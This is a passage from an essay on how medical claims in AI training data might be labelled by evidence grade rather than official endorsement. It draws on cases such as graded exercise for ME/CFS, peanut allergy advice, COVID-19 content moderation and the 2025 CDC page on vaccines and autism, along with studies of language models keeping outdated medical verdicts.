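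Thresholds are harder because the grade itself includes a value judgment. Cochrane's confidence interval for exercise excludes zero effect but would cross a threshold of 2 points, so the grade depends on the smallest improvement patients consider worth having. Choosing the threshold remains a value judgment even if the label states it.

### Three labelling rules for one claim

Graded exercise is a good test of how a developer might handle disagreement between expert bodies, because both bodies published their reasons. The table shows a short training passage written under each of three rules.

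| Rule | Training text | What a model would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| One official verdict | Do not offer graded exercise therapy to people with ME/CFS. | The therapy is wrong for these patients, for an unstated reason |
| Each body's grade with its reasons | Cochrane rates the evidence that exercise reduces fatigue at the end of treatment as moderate, after pooling seven trials. NICE rates the evidence on graded exercise low or very low because patients knew their treatment and rated their own symptoms, many trials were small, and most did not require post-exertional malaise. | How much each body trusts the evidence, and why they differ |
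| Evidence without a verdict | In seven unblinded trials, patients who exercised rated their fatigue 3.4 points lower on a 33-point scale when treatment ended. Later differences were uncertain. In interviews, some patients said that the therapy had made them worse. | The main results, without a judgment of how far to trust them |

A single verdict is short and easy to check, and it gives the model a clear answer. But the developer has to choose which body's verdict to use, and from what date. The verdicts from NICE in 2007, Cochrane in 2019 and NICE in 2021 would each have taught the model something different, and an official verdict can also change for political reasons without any new research. The verdict in the table also doesn't cover whether exercise reduces fatigue, so a model asked this by a patient would have to guess. It could easily guess that "exercise doesn't work", which goes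 further than NICE did. The same model might refuse to help a physiotherapist plan a flexible programme, although NICE permits one.

Stating the evidence alone still defers to whoever chose to report results at the end of treatment. A passage reporting PACE's results after two and a half years would be just as accurate but would leave the opposite impression. This rule also leaves the hardest judgment to the model, and the models that Polzak and colleagues tested were worst at recognising uncertain effects. Most patients would also struggle to know what 3.4 points means for their daily life.

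Recording both grades with their reasons lets a model explain the disagreement and suggest what might resolve it, such as a trial that recruits only patients with post-exertional malaise and measures their activity objectively. This makes the passage longer, and if a paraphrase omits the reasons, the model learns only that one body said "moderate" and another said "low".

Combining the rules is probably best for this claim. The text would give the trial results at both time points, then each grade with its reasons, and then, in a separate sentence, NICE's advice with its country and year. This should all be in one passage, because a model trained on the opposing verdicts only in separate documents would tend to reproduce one or the other and never describe the dispute.

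Nobody seems to have trained models under these three rules and compared them. Researchers could do so fairly inexpensively with synthetic documents. They could ask each model whether exercise reduces fatigue, what NICE advises and why other reviewers disagree, and then have it write a treatment plan.

### False balance

False balance presents two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. A falsely balanced sentence about graded exercise might read "some experts believe that exercise helps people with ME/CFS, while others believe that it harms them". That sentence omits the size of the benefit, the timing and the quality of the trials. It also omits much that the two sides agree on. White and colleagues accept that just telling patients to exercise more may make them worse and that exercise therapy doesn't help everyone, and NICE bases its advice on the same points. A model trained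 on the sentence would treat those points as unsettled too.

Recording each body's grade makes false balance more likely if any organisation can enter the record. Suppose a health agency announced that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer and cited no new studies. A label that gave half its space to the agency would badly mislead a model. It would be reasonable to record a body's grade only if the body states the exact claim, lists the studies it used and gives reasons that others can check. NICE, Cochrane, IARC and NutriRECS all meet that condition. An agency that only issued the announcement would not, but the model could still learn that the agency had said it.

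Counting the expert bodies on each side is not enough to decide what to label as fact. Ten reviews of the same eight trials contain no more patients than one review does. Reviews can also share reviewers, as when Guyatt worked on both the meat recommendation and the McMaster reviews. A minority can also have good reasons for its view, as did the three NutriRECS members who would have advised people to eat less meat.

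Whether a label should report agreement or disagreement among experts depends on the claim. The main reviews of medical transition agree that most of the evidence is weak, so a label stating that experts are split over its strength would be false balance. But experts disagree about what doctors should do given that evidence, and it would be just as wrong to label any one answer as the consensus.

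## How often does medicine reverse itself, and do models keep the old verdicts?

Expert bodies can agree for years and still be wrong. National stroke guidelines used to recommend thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in patients' legs. In 2009, a trial with about 2,500 patients found clots in 10.0% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Side effects were more common in the stocking group, at 5% against 1%. This was a medical reversal, meaning that a randomised trial found an established practice to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. A model trained on text from before 2009 would have learned that the stockings work, while one trained today will have both the old recommendation and the trial's result in its training data.

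### Reversals among the practices that researchers test

The stockings are one of 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues collected in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), which covers up to 15 years of three leading journals. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, of which 1,373 tested something new and 1,644 tested practices that doctors already used. The existing practice failed in 415 trials, but they excluded 19 of these because a systematic review contradicted the trial.

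The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials but 24% of the trials of established practice. The 24% figure matters more here, because a new treatment that fails its first trial was never standard advice for a model to learn.

The 24% can't be applied to practices that nobody has tested, so it doesn't show that a quarter of medicine is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results, which would both push the figure up. On the other hand, some useless practices escape testing because everyone believes in them, and companies have little reason to test a product that already sells. Industry was the only funder of 9% of the reversal trials, though it funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials over a similar period. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

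The definition of a reversal is also broad. A trial generally counts against a practice if its main result misses statistical significance, even when the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. The catalogue includes breast cancer screening for women in their forties, based on a trial of 160,921 women. The relative risk of death from breast cancer was 0.83, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.04, which ranges from a third fewer deaths to slightly more. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40.

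Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review of each practice. Reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive about 109, and the other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals would lower the rate from 24% to 13%. Tayebi Arasteh's dataset labels all 395 practices he took from this catalogue "false". That label is too strong for a case like breast screening. "One large trial found no clear benefit" would be a better training label.

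Cancer medicine has a lower rate. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals in three cancer journals, or 13% of the 495 trials that tested established practices. Doctors had used the overturned practices for a median of at least nine years before the trials that reversed them, and had used one for 50 years. Training data collected during those years would have included plenty of text recommending those practices and little that questioned them.

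### Which recommendations last

Counting reversals in trials leaves out advice that nobody tested. Neuman and colleagues (2014) instead checked whether 619 recommendations from 11 heart guidelines survived into the next edition, and in what form. All 619 were class I, the strongest category that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association use.

The new editions kept 495 of them, or 80.0%. They downgraded 8.9% and reversed two, or 0.3%, according to Medical News Today. They omitted the other 67, or 10.8%, according to Internal Medicine World Report. A committee can drop a recommendation because it has lost confidence in the advice or because the advice has become too obvious to print, so the share that failed is between 9% and 20%.

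The guidelines also recorded the type of evidence behind most recommendations. Committees kept 90.5% of those backed by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those backed by one trial or observational studies, and 73.7% of those backed only by expert opinion. The rest were changed or omitted. All 619 had the same endorsement at the same strength, so this is close to a direct comparison between labelling by endorsement and labelling by evidence. Only the evidence label would have separated the recommendations more likely to be kept from the others.

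The comparison is imperfect. The committees could see the evidence ratings when they revised the guidelines and may have been more willing to drop low-rated recommendations. They could also have kept recommendations that were wrong. Retention ranged from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another, so whether a recommendation was kept depended heavily on which guideline it was in.

Good evidence is also scarce in some parts of the field. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, finds that in areas such as heart rhythm disorders and valve disease, only 3% to 9% of recommendations had the highest level of evidence. A model trained only on the best-supported advice would learn very little about these areas.

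### Peanuts

In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts until they were three. The British government had given similar advice two years earlier. The theory was that an infant's immature immune system might become sensitised to peanuts. No trial had tested avoiding only peanuts. One American trial had kept several foods away from high-risk infants, but its early benefit had disappeared by age seven.

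The academy withdrew the advice in 2008 because it could find no convincing evidence that waiting helped. That year, researchers reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel, where babies often eat peanut snacks. Because the comparison was observational, it could only suggest that eating peanuts early protects children.

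The LEAP trial, published in 2015, confirmed that eating peanut from infancy reduces the risk of peanut allergy in high-risk children. The trial enrolled 640 infants between four and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Half ate peanut regularly and half avoided it. At age five, 17.2% of the children who had avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those who had eaten it. In 2017, a panel convened by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended giving peanut to the highest-risk infants from four to six months, preferably after an allergy test.

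Suppose a developer had trained a model in 2005 on text with authority labels. The text would have said that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends keeping peanuts from high-risk children until age three. The model would probably have learned that avoidance prevents allergy, and would have told parents so. If the LEAP results apply, that advice would have caused about 14 extra allergies for every 100 high-risk infants whose parents followed it.

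An evidence label in the text would have marked the claim that avoiding peanuts prevents peanut allergy as very uncertain, because no trial had tested it. The model couldn't have advised parents to introduce peanuts early, since nobody yet knew that this worked, but it could have described the official advice as a precaution based on theory. Some parents would still have followed that advice, which would have been reasonable at the time.

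The evidence label would also have needed less correction later. "Very uncertain" was accurate in 2000, 2005 and 2008, and became outdated in 2015, when the answer became known. The authority label was misleading from the start, though readers would have had no way to tell.

### When pooled studies were ahead of the experts

With peanuts, the evidence was missing. In other cases researchers had already published it, but nobody had added it up.

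Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts*, pooled decades of trials of heart attack treatments, adding them one at a time in the order they appeared. They compared each result with what textbooks and review articles recommended at the time. By about 1973, the pooled trials of clot-dissolving drugs showed a statistically significant reduction in deaths, but most experts didn't recommend the drugs for routine use until the late 1980s.

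The same team's calculations for streptokinase, one of these drugs, show how little the later trials added. In 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients gave an odds ratio for death of 0.74. By 1988 there were 33 trials with almost 37,000 patients, and the ratio was 0.77. Many of the experts also made the opposite mistake by recommending routine lidocaine, a drug meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, although the pooled trials never showed that it saved lives.

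This comparison benefits from hindsight. Hardly anyone was doing meta-analyses in medicine in 1973, and recalculating a result after every trial increases the risk of a false positive. The early trials also used different doses and started treatment at different times, so a careful rater might have given them only moderate certainty. But a model that had learned "these drugs probably reduce deaths" in 1975 would have been more accurate than the textbooks for over a decade.

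The second case is infant sleeping position. From the 1940s to the 1980s, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) pooled the observational studies in order of publication. By 1970, the odds of sudden infant death were already 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those on their backs (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Advice to put babies on their fronts remained common until 1988. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the US and Australasia.

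Under GRADE, the observational evidence in 1970 would have had low certainty at best, because the confidence interval extended well below the threshold for a large effect. A developer who filtered out everything below moderate certainty would therefore have removed the warning. If the filter had also accepted official advice as a mark of quality, the model would have learned only the dangerous recommendation.

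Labeling both claims with evidence grades would have worked better. "Sleeping on the front may increase the risk of sudden death" had weak evidence, while "sleeping on the front is safer" had only a theory about choking. Neither claim would have earned a good grade, but a parent who knew both grades would have had clear reason to choose the back. Evidence with a low grade can be enough to act on when one option has no drawback and the other could be fatal.

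### When the trials themselves are discredited

Evidence labels fail when the evidence is false. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors hoped that giving them around the time of surgery would prevent heart attacks. The Dutch DECREASE trials reported large benefits. In 2008, POISE, a much larger international trial with 8,351 patients, found that the beta-blocker metoprolol prevented some heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. About 3.1% of patients on the drug died within 30 days, compared with 2.3% on a placebo.

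The European Society of Cardiology still recommended beta-blockers for some surgical patients in its 2009 guideline. The lead researcher on the DECREASE trials also chaired the guideline committee. His university hospital in Rotterdam dismissed him in 2011 over breaches of research integrity, and its inquiries found serious problems with the data from several of the trials.

Bouri, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2014) then repeated the meta-analysis without the DECREASE trials. In the nine remaining trials, with 10,529 patients, starting beta-blockers before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27% (confidence interval 1% to 60%). Most of the patients came from POISE, so this result largely reflects one trial of one drug at a fairly high dose.

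A model trained in 2010 would have done badly under either label. The authority label would have been based on the European recommendation. The evidence label would have been based partly on the DECREASE results, because a risk-of-bias checklist relies on what researchers report about their methods, and an unreliable trial can report sound methods. A careful rater would at least have noticed that DECREASE and POISE disagreed and lowered the rating for inconsistency.

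The two labels differ more in how they could be corrected. If the evidence label had listed its trials, software could have found every label that relied on DECREASE and flagged it for recalculation as soon as the inquiry reported. A developer using the authority label would have had to wait until the society revised its guideline in 2014.

### Do models keep the old verdicts?

In the most direct test, Vladika and colleagues used the Cochrane library to find 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed in 512 of them (33%). They sorted verdicts into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and two people checked all 512 by hand.

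Few of these changes were full reversals. In 237 cases, new research changed the verdict from "not enough information" to "supported" or "refuted", so a model that had learned the old verdict would only have been too cautious. In 160 cases, a firm verdict changed to "not enough information". In the remaining 115 cases, or 7% of the questions that Cochrane reviewed again, the verdict switched between "supported" and "refuted".

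Vladika and colleagues then put the 512 questions to eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, without letting them look anything up. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. The paper presents this as reliance on outdated knowledge, but guessing at random among the three possible answers would have produced the outdated verdict 33% of the time. Always answering "not enough information", the most common old verdict, would have produced it 46% of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better.

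The result therefore shows that these models knew little about the questions, and is only weak evidence that they remembered the old answers. Their scores across all 16,501 Cochrane questions are more suggestive, because the average was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. A 2023 training cutoff can't explain a decline that starts so much earlier. The decline fits better with the finding that titles of older reviews appear more often in Dolma, the training corpus of OLMo 2.

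A later test distinguishes answers that models remember from guesses. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. Each question had five options: one that matched the current guideline, one that matched an older version, two plausible answers that had appeared in neither, and "I don't know". The table gives results for four of the 14 models tested.

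| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Either of the two invented answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 gave the outdated answer to about a seventh of these questions, roughly ten times as often as it gave either of the invented answers. If it had been guessing when it went wrong, it would have chosen all three about equally often, so models do keep old verdicts. The share of outdated answers could be higher in ordinary use, because these questions named the guideline and its year, which patients rarely do.

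Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. When asked what an older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. In another test, GPT-5 had to say whether it agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. It switched from one to the other at the right time in 3.6% of cases. Such a model may have learned both recommendations without learning which one replaced the other.

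No published study seems to have measured how often models released in 2026 give outdated medical answers from memory. Newer models probably know more of the current guidelines, but the cause suggested by Guan and colleagues would affect them too.

### Retraining

Retraining a model on newer text is the most thorough way to update it, but it is expensive and doesn't remove the old verdicts, because a new copy of the web still contains the old pages. Adding the right documents may not be enough. Two of the models that Vladika and colleagues tested had been trained further on abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, which includes the Cochrane reviews. These two scored 33 and 35 out of 100 on the latest verdicts, while the general models scored between 26 and 34.

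A developer who retrains should therefore also reduce the influence of superseded text. This is fairly easy for the reviews themselves, since Cochrane links each version to the one it replaces. It is much harder for the thousands of news stories and forum posts that repeat an old conclusion without naming its source.

### Editing what a model has stored

Knowledge editing methods are meant to change one fact without retraining the whole model. Some find the weights that seem to hold the fact and alter them, while others store the correction in an added component. Developers have reported success rates above 90% for these methods on general facts, such as who holds a job.

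Medical facts have proved much harder to edit. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried six editing methods on medical exam questions that three small models had got wrong. After most edits, the model still answered fewer than half of the edited questions correctly. The edits also damaged other knowledge. With LoRA, a common method of light retraining, an eight-billion-parameter model got 46.6% of the edited questions right on one exam, but it failed 29% of a set of other questions it had previously answered correctly.

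Chen and colleagues' edits worked better, by up to 11.3%, when they taught the model both the answer and an explanation of it. This fits the case for including the reasons for a grade in training text, though these explanations were about medicine, not the quality of evidence.

Even a successful edit may not change what a model recommends. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, collected 6,196 results from cancer trials, each stating whether one treatment was better than another, worse or no different. They used 12 methods, including editing, further training and retrieval, to teach five models 283 results from 2025 onwards. Most methods taught the models to answer the original question and paraphrases of it. The models did much worse when the question named the treatments in the opposite order, so a model could learn that A is worse than B without reliably learning that B is better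 than A. None of the methods meaningfully improved the models' open-ended comparisons or treatment recommendations. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

A revised guideline or a retracted trial can also change many related facts at once, but most medical editing methods handle one fact at a time, according to *MedREK* (2025). Further training can also undo edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) made 1,000 edits of general facts to Llama 2 and then trained it on unrelated material. In the worst case, the share of successful edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. A developer who corrected a drug dose and later trained the model to be more polite would have to check the dose again.

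Deleting a discredited claim is no easier. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make models forget 141 claims from retracted papers. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims and trained the models to forget the answers to one set. With one method, OLMo 3's accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on that set but only from 85% to 78% on the other, so the training had mostly affected answers to the particular questions it used and had not removed the claims from the model.

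Another method did make a Llama model fail both sets, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 65% to 51%. Using this method to remove the beta-blocker trials from a model would do more harm than good. Removing them is also the wrong aim, because a doctor may well ask why the advice changed, and a model couldn't explain that without information about the discredited trials.

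### Looking up the current review

A model can also search for the latest evidence when someone asks a question. This doesn't require changing its weights, and updates take effect as soon as the database changes. Vladika and colleagues tried the simplest version by giving five models the first PubMed result for each of the 512 questions. Scores on the latest verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best was only 42 out of 100. The first search result is often an older review or not a review at all.

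More elaborate search doesn't always help. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of research tools called ToolUniverse, its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%. With a different system, Biomni, accuracy fell to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the model found the right guideline but also collected other documents that may have conflicted with it, and it answered incorrectly.

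Even when a search finds exactly the right page, a model may not fully use it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* by giving 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline for each of 1,709 changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but its answer fully reflected the new recommendation in only 77.9%. The missing part was sometimes a minor detail, but in a sample of answers from a smaller model, two clinicians judged 144 to be incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

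The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added something new. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content overall from 5.9% to 4.3%, but it did not fully reflect the changes any more often. Zeng and colleagues don't report this breakdown for the larger models. If they share this weakness, it would be a problem for evidence grading, where many updates would change only the certainty of a claim.

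Despite these faults, looking things up is the best of the three remedies for verdicts that change. Anyone can inspect the page the model used, and correcting an error doesn't risk damaging the model's other knowledge. Models still need training for when they answer without searching, and to learn that medical verdicts have dates and grades. A developer could avoid the problem Zeng and colleagues found with grades by having ordinary software copy the current grade and its date from the database into the answer, so the model doesn't have to restate them.

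## What happens when an official verdict is built into an information system?

A model that looks up the current verdict depends on whoever maintains the database. Social media companies relied on health authorities in a similar way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they used the authorities' positions to decide which posts to remove. By then, the World Health Organization had made a serious mistake about how the virus spreads.

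### "Not airborne"

On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced on social media, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spreads mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech. Most droplets soon fall to the ground, so people can avoid them by standing a metre or more apart. A virus that stays in the air can build up in a closed room, which makes ventilation and better masks more important.

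The WHO's scientific brief that week cited an analysis that had reported no airborne transmission in 75,465 cases in China. But doctors had known about the virus for only three months, and few researchers had looked for airborne spread. There was very weak evidence either that the virus was airborne or that it was not, but the WHO presented the second claim as a fact.

In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health bodies to recognise airborne spread. The WHO replied within days that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public advice described such spread clearly from April 2021 and used the word "airborne" from December 2021, 21 months after the original post. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, later said she regretted that the WHO hadn't acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

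"No airborne spread reported so far, few studies" would have been an accurate label in March 2020 and an easy one to update.

### Health authorities as the standard for removing posts

In May 2020, YouTube published a policy against videos that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities on the treatment, prevention, diagnosis or transmission of COVID-19. Taken literally, it banned an aerosol scientist from explaining that the virus was airborne. It isn't clear that YouTube ever enforced it that way, but it made no exception for cases where those authorities were wrong.

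YouTube enforced its rule on masks in August 2021, when it suspended Rand Paul, a US senator and eye doctor, for a week over a video in which he said that most masks sold over the counter don't work. The trials of masks were inconclusive, so they justified neither his claim nor YouTube's rule, which treated the effectiveness of masks as settled.

Facebook's best-known reversal concerned the origin of the COVID-19 virus. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, it began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped removing them on 26 May, citing ongoing investigations. Nobody had discovered where the virus came from in those 15 weeks, but more scientists and politicians were openly saying that a laboratory accident was possible. "Man-made" and "leaked from a laboratory" are separate claims, because a laboratory can leak a natural virus, but a moderator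 working quickly could easily confuse them.

There were good reasons for these rules, despite their failures. In Iran, hundreds of people died in early 2020 after drinking methanol, many of them because they believed alcohol would protect them against COVID-19. Facebook removed more than 12 million posts between March and October 2020, and YouTube had removed over a million videos by August 2021, including ones that promoted false cures. Moderators can't appraise clinical trials, and most people would trust a health agency's judgment over a technology company's. The agencies were also right that most of the claims on the lists were false, such as the claim that drinking bleach is beneficial.

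The rules seem to have achieved less than one would expect from the number of removals. Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook took down some anti-vaccine content but overall engagement with such content did not fall. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as posts that fact-checkers had flagged. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate news stories about rare deaths after vaccination, presented in a misleading way. A rule that compares each statement with an official position can't catch such posts.

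YouTube retired its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it would give creators banned under retired rules a way to return. That October, executives from Meta and Google testified that the Biden administration had pressured them but that they had made their own decisions, according to KFF's *CDC Vaccine Panel Ends Universal Hepatitis B Recommendation* (2025). A government can therefore influence a system like this both by setting the official position and by pressing companies to enforce it.

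YouTube's original wording, "the WHO or local health authorities", also implied that the two would agree. Since November 2025, they have disagreed about one of the most studied questions in vaccine safety.

### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main US public health agency and part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Until November 2025, the CDC told parents on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November, it changed the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

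The suspicion that vaccines cause autism began with a fraudulent 1998 study, later retracted by the journal, of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Since then, researchers in seven countries have done more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people, according to the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Cochrane's 2021 review of the MMR vaccine pooled two Danish studies of 1,194,764 children and found autism slightly less often in vaccinated children (rate ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.01). A WHO committee that reviewed 31 more recent studies also found no causal link, according to the advocacy group Protect Our Care.

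Suppose 1 in 100 unvaccinated children is autistic. The upper end of Cochrane's interval would then mean one extra case among every 10,000 vaccinated children. No study could shrink that possibility to zero, so a critic can always say that research hasn't ruled out a link. GRADE deals with this by having raters state a threshold, but the new page doesn't state one.

HHS used the language of evidence to defend the change. Its communications director told CBS News that the update reflected a commitment to "gold standard science". On the page, the department cites the Data Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of federal information, and quotes official reviews with references.

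The argument has some substance. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 2021 a federal research agency found no new studies. The statement that no vaccine causes autism therefore went further than that vaccine's own formal grade. A precise label would have distinguished the MMR vaccine, for which large studies showed no association, from vaccines that had few direct studies and no good evidence of a link.

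HHS did not make that distinction in its headline claim. Further down, the CDC page acknowledges that official reviews found "a high strength of evidence" for no association with the MMR vaccine. HHS also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, yet its own timeline includes one such study that reviewers examined and discounted. That study relied on voluntary reports of side effects and had no unvaccinated comparison group.

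The new text leaves out research that the old page cited on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and on the total number of antigens (substances that provoke an immune response) in children's vaccines. Instead it quotes a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium, a figure from the supplement to a Danish study. The page does include the study's main result, which was no increased risk. The study examined 50 conditions in several groups of children, and about one comparison in 20 would reach statistical significance by chance. Under Core GRADE, reviewers should name a few subgroup differences in advance to prevent this kind of selection.

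CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at HHS had devised the change without input from the relevant staff. The agency had previously changed such pages only after consulting experts at two of its centres. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered the change himself. KFF Health News reports that Daniel Jernigan, a former director of a CDC centre, described the department's approach as "decision-based evidence making".

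The CDC page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. In April 2026 the footnote still attributed this to an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee and a doctor who had voted to confirm Kennedy. In July the agency replaced that footnote with one saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that Cassidy considered the edit a "sign of good faith" and agreed to back the nominee for CDC director, though he still called the page wrong.

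The rest of the text was unchanged in early September 2026. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link by August.

### What a model tied to the CDC would have learned

The damage would have depended on how the developer had built the CDC's authority into the model. A model that looked up the agency's position for each answer would have changed its advice to parents the day the page changed, while one trained in mid-2025 would have kept the old, better answer until its next training run.

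In that next run, a source tag reading "CDC" could have made the model learn the new claim more firmly because of the agency's long record of accuracy, as in the experiments with random tags. Software that extracts claims could have recorded both "vaccines do not cause autism" and its denial from the same page, each as endorsed by the CDC.

An evidence label tied to a list of studies would have stayed much the same, because the department's reinterpretation didn't alter the Danish results. Changing the label would have required new data or a specific fault in the old studies.

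No published test seems to isolate the page's effect on chatbots. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all 11 myths tested, even when the user claimed to firmly believe them, but developers had trained all three models before the change. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the US government's new chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got both correct and incorrect answers.

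Repetition probably gives a general-purpose model some protection, because thousands of other pages state that vaccines don't cause autism. That protection would be weaker on an obscure question, where an official page may be one of only a few sources. The risk grows as more people get health information from chatbots. A third of US adults did so in the past year, according to a KFF poll.

### Wikipedia's rule for medical articles

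Wikipedia's guideline for medical claims would have handled the CDC page fairly well. Editors following it should prefer systematic reviews and other reviews in reputable journals, ideally from the past five years or so, as well as medical textbooks and guidelines or position statements from national and international expert bodies. They should avoid relying on single studies.

Under the guideline, an official body's formal scientific report can be as authoritative as the best journal reviews, but its public information pages are generally less authoritative than the medical literature behind them. An editor who cited the new CDC page against Cochrane's review would therefore have a weak case, whatever the agency's standing.

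Anyone can challenge a statement on Wikipedia by editing the article or arguing on its discussion page. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, so a reader can see what the article used to claim, who changed it and what reason they gave. CDC officials had to describe the equivalent details to reporters anonymously.

The guideline doesn't fully separate evidence from endorsement, because a position statement counts as an ideal source even if its evidence is weak. The guideline also depends on volunteers who know the literature and have the patience to argue. Administrators limit who can edit the most disputed articles. Editors can also disagree about what the guideline covers. In 2021, they argued at length about whether the origin of COVID-19 was a medical question.

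### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to state plainly what the evidence clearly establishes and to avoid false balance.

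In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable evidence, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident answer scores 4 points if right and 0 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 3 if right and 1 if wrong, and silence scores 2. If the model has probability p of being right, confidence scores 4p on average and hedging scores 1 + 2p. Confidence is best when p is above 50% and silence is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident error instead loses 4 points, hedging is best between 50% and about 83%.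 Medical answers need a heavy penalty like this because a confident error can injure someone.

Both documents put evidence above endorsement, but they mainly govern how a finished model answers. They don't cover which medical text a developer should include in pretraining or how much weight to give it. A model that follows them can still be wrong if it misjudges the evidence or has learned a popular misconception. The model also has the difficult task of deciding when to depart from an official position. Doing so should take strong evidence, because a patient is usually better off with a health agency's advice than with a chatbot's independent reading of the trials.

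Elon Musk's company xAI proposed something much closer to grading the corpus. In June 2025, Musk announced that it would use its Grok model "to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He also asked users to send in facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". He gave no standard for what counted as an error. xAI doesn't seem to have published how far it carried out the plan.

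That October xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok accepts or rejects them. If xAI had trained later models on text like this, they could have picked up Grok's mistakes. Grading needs rules that people outside the company can apply, and xAI published none with its plan.

### Government rules on truthful models

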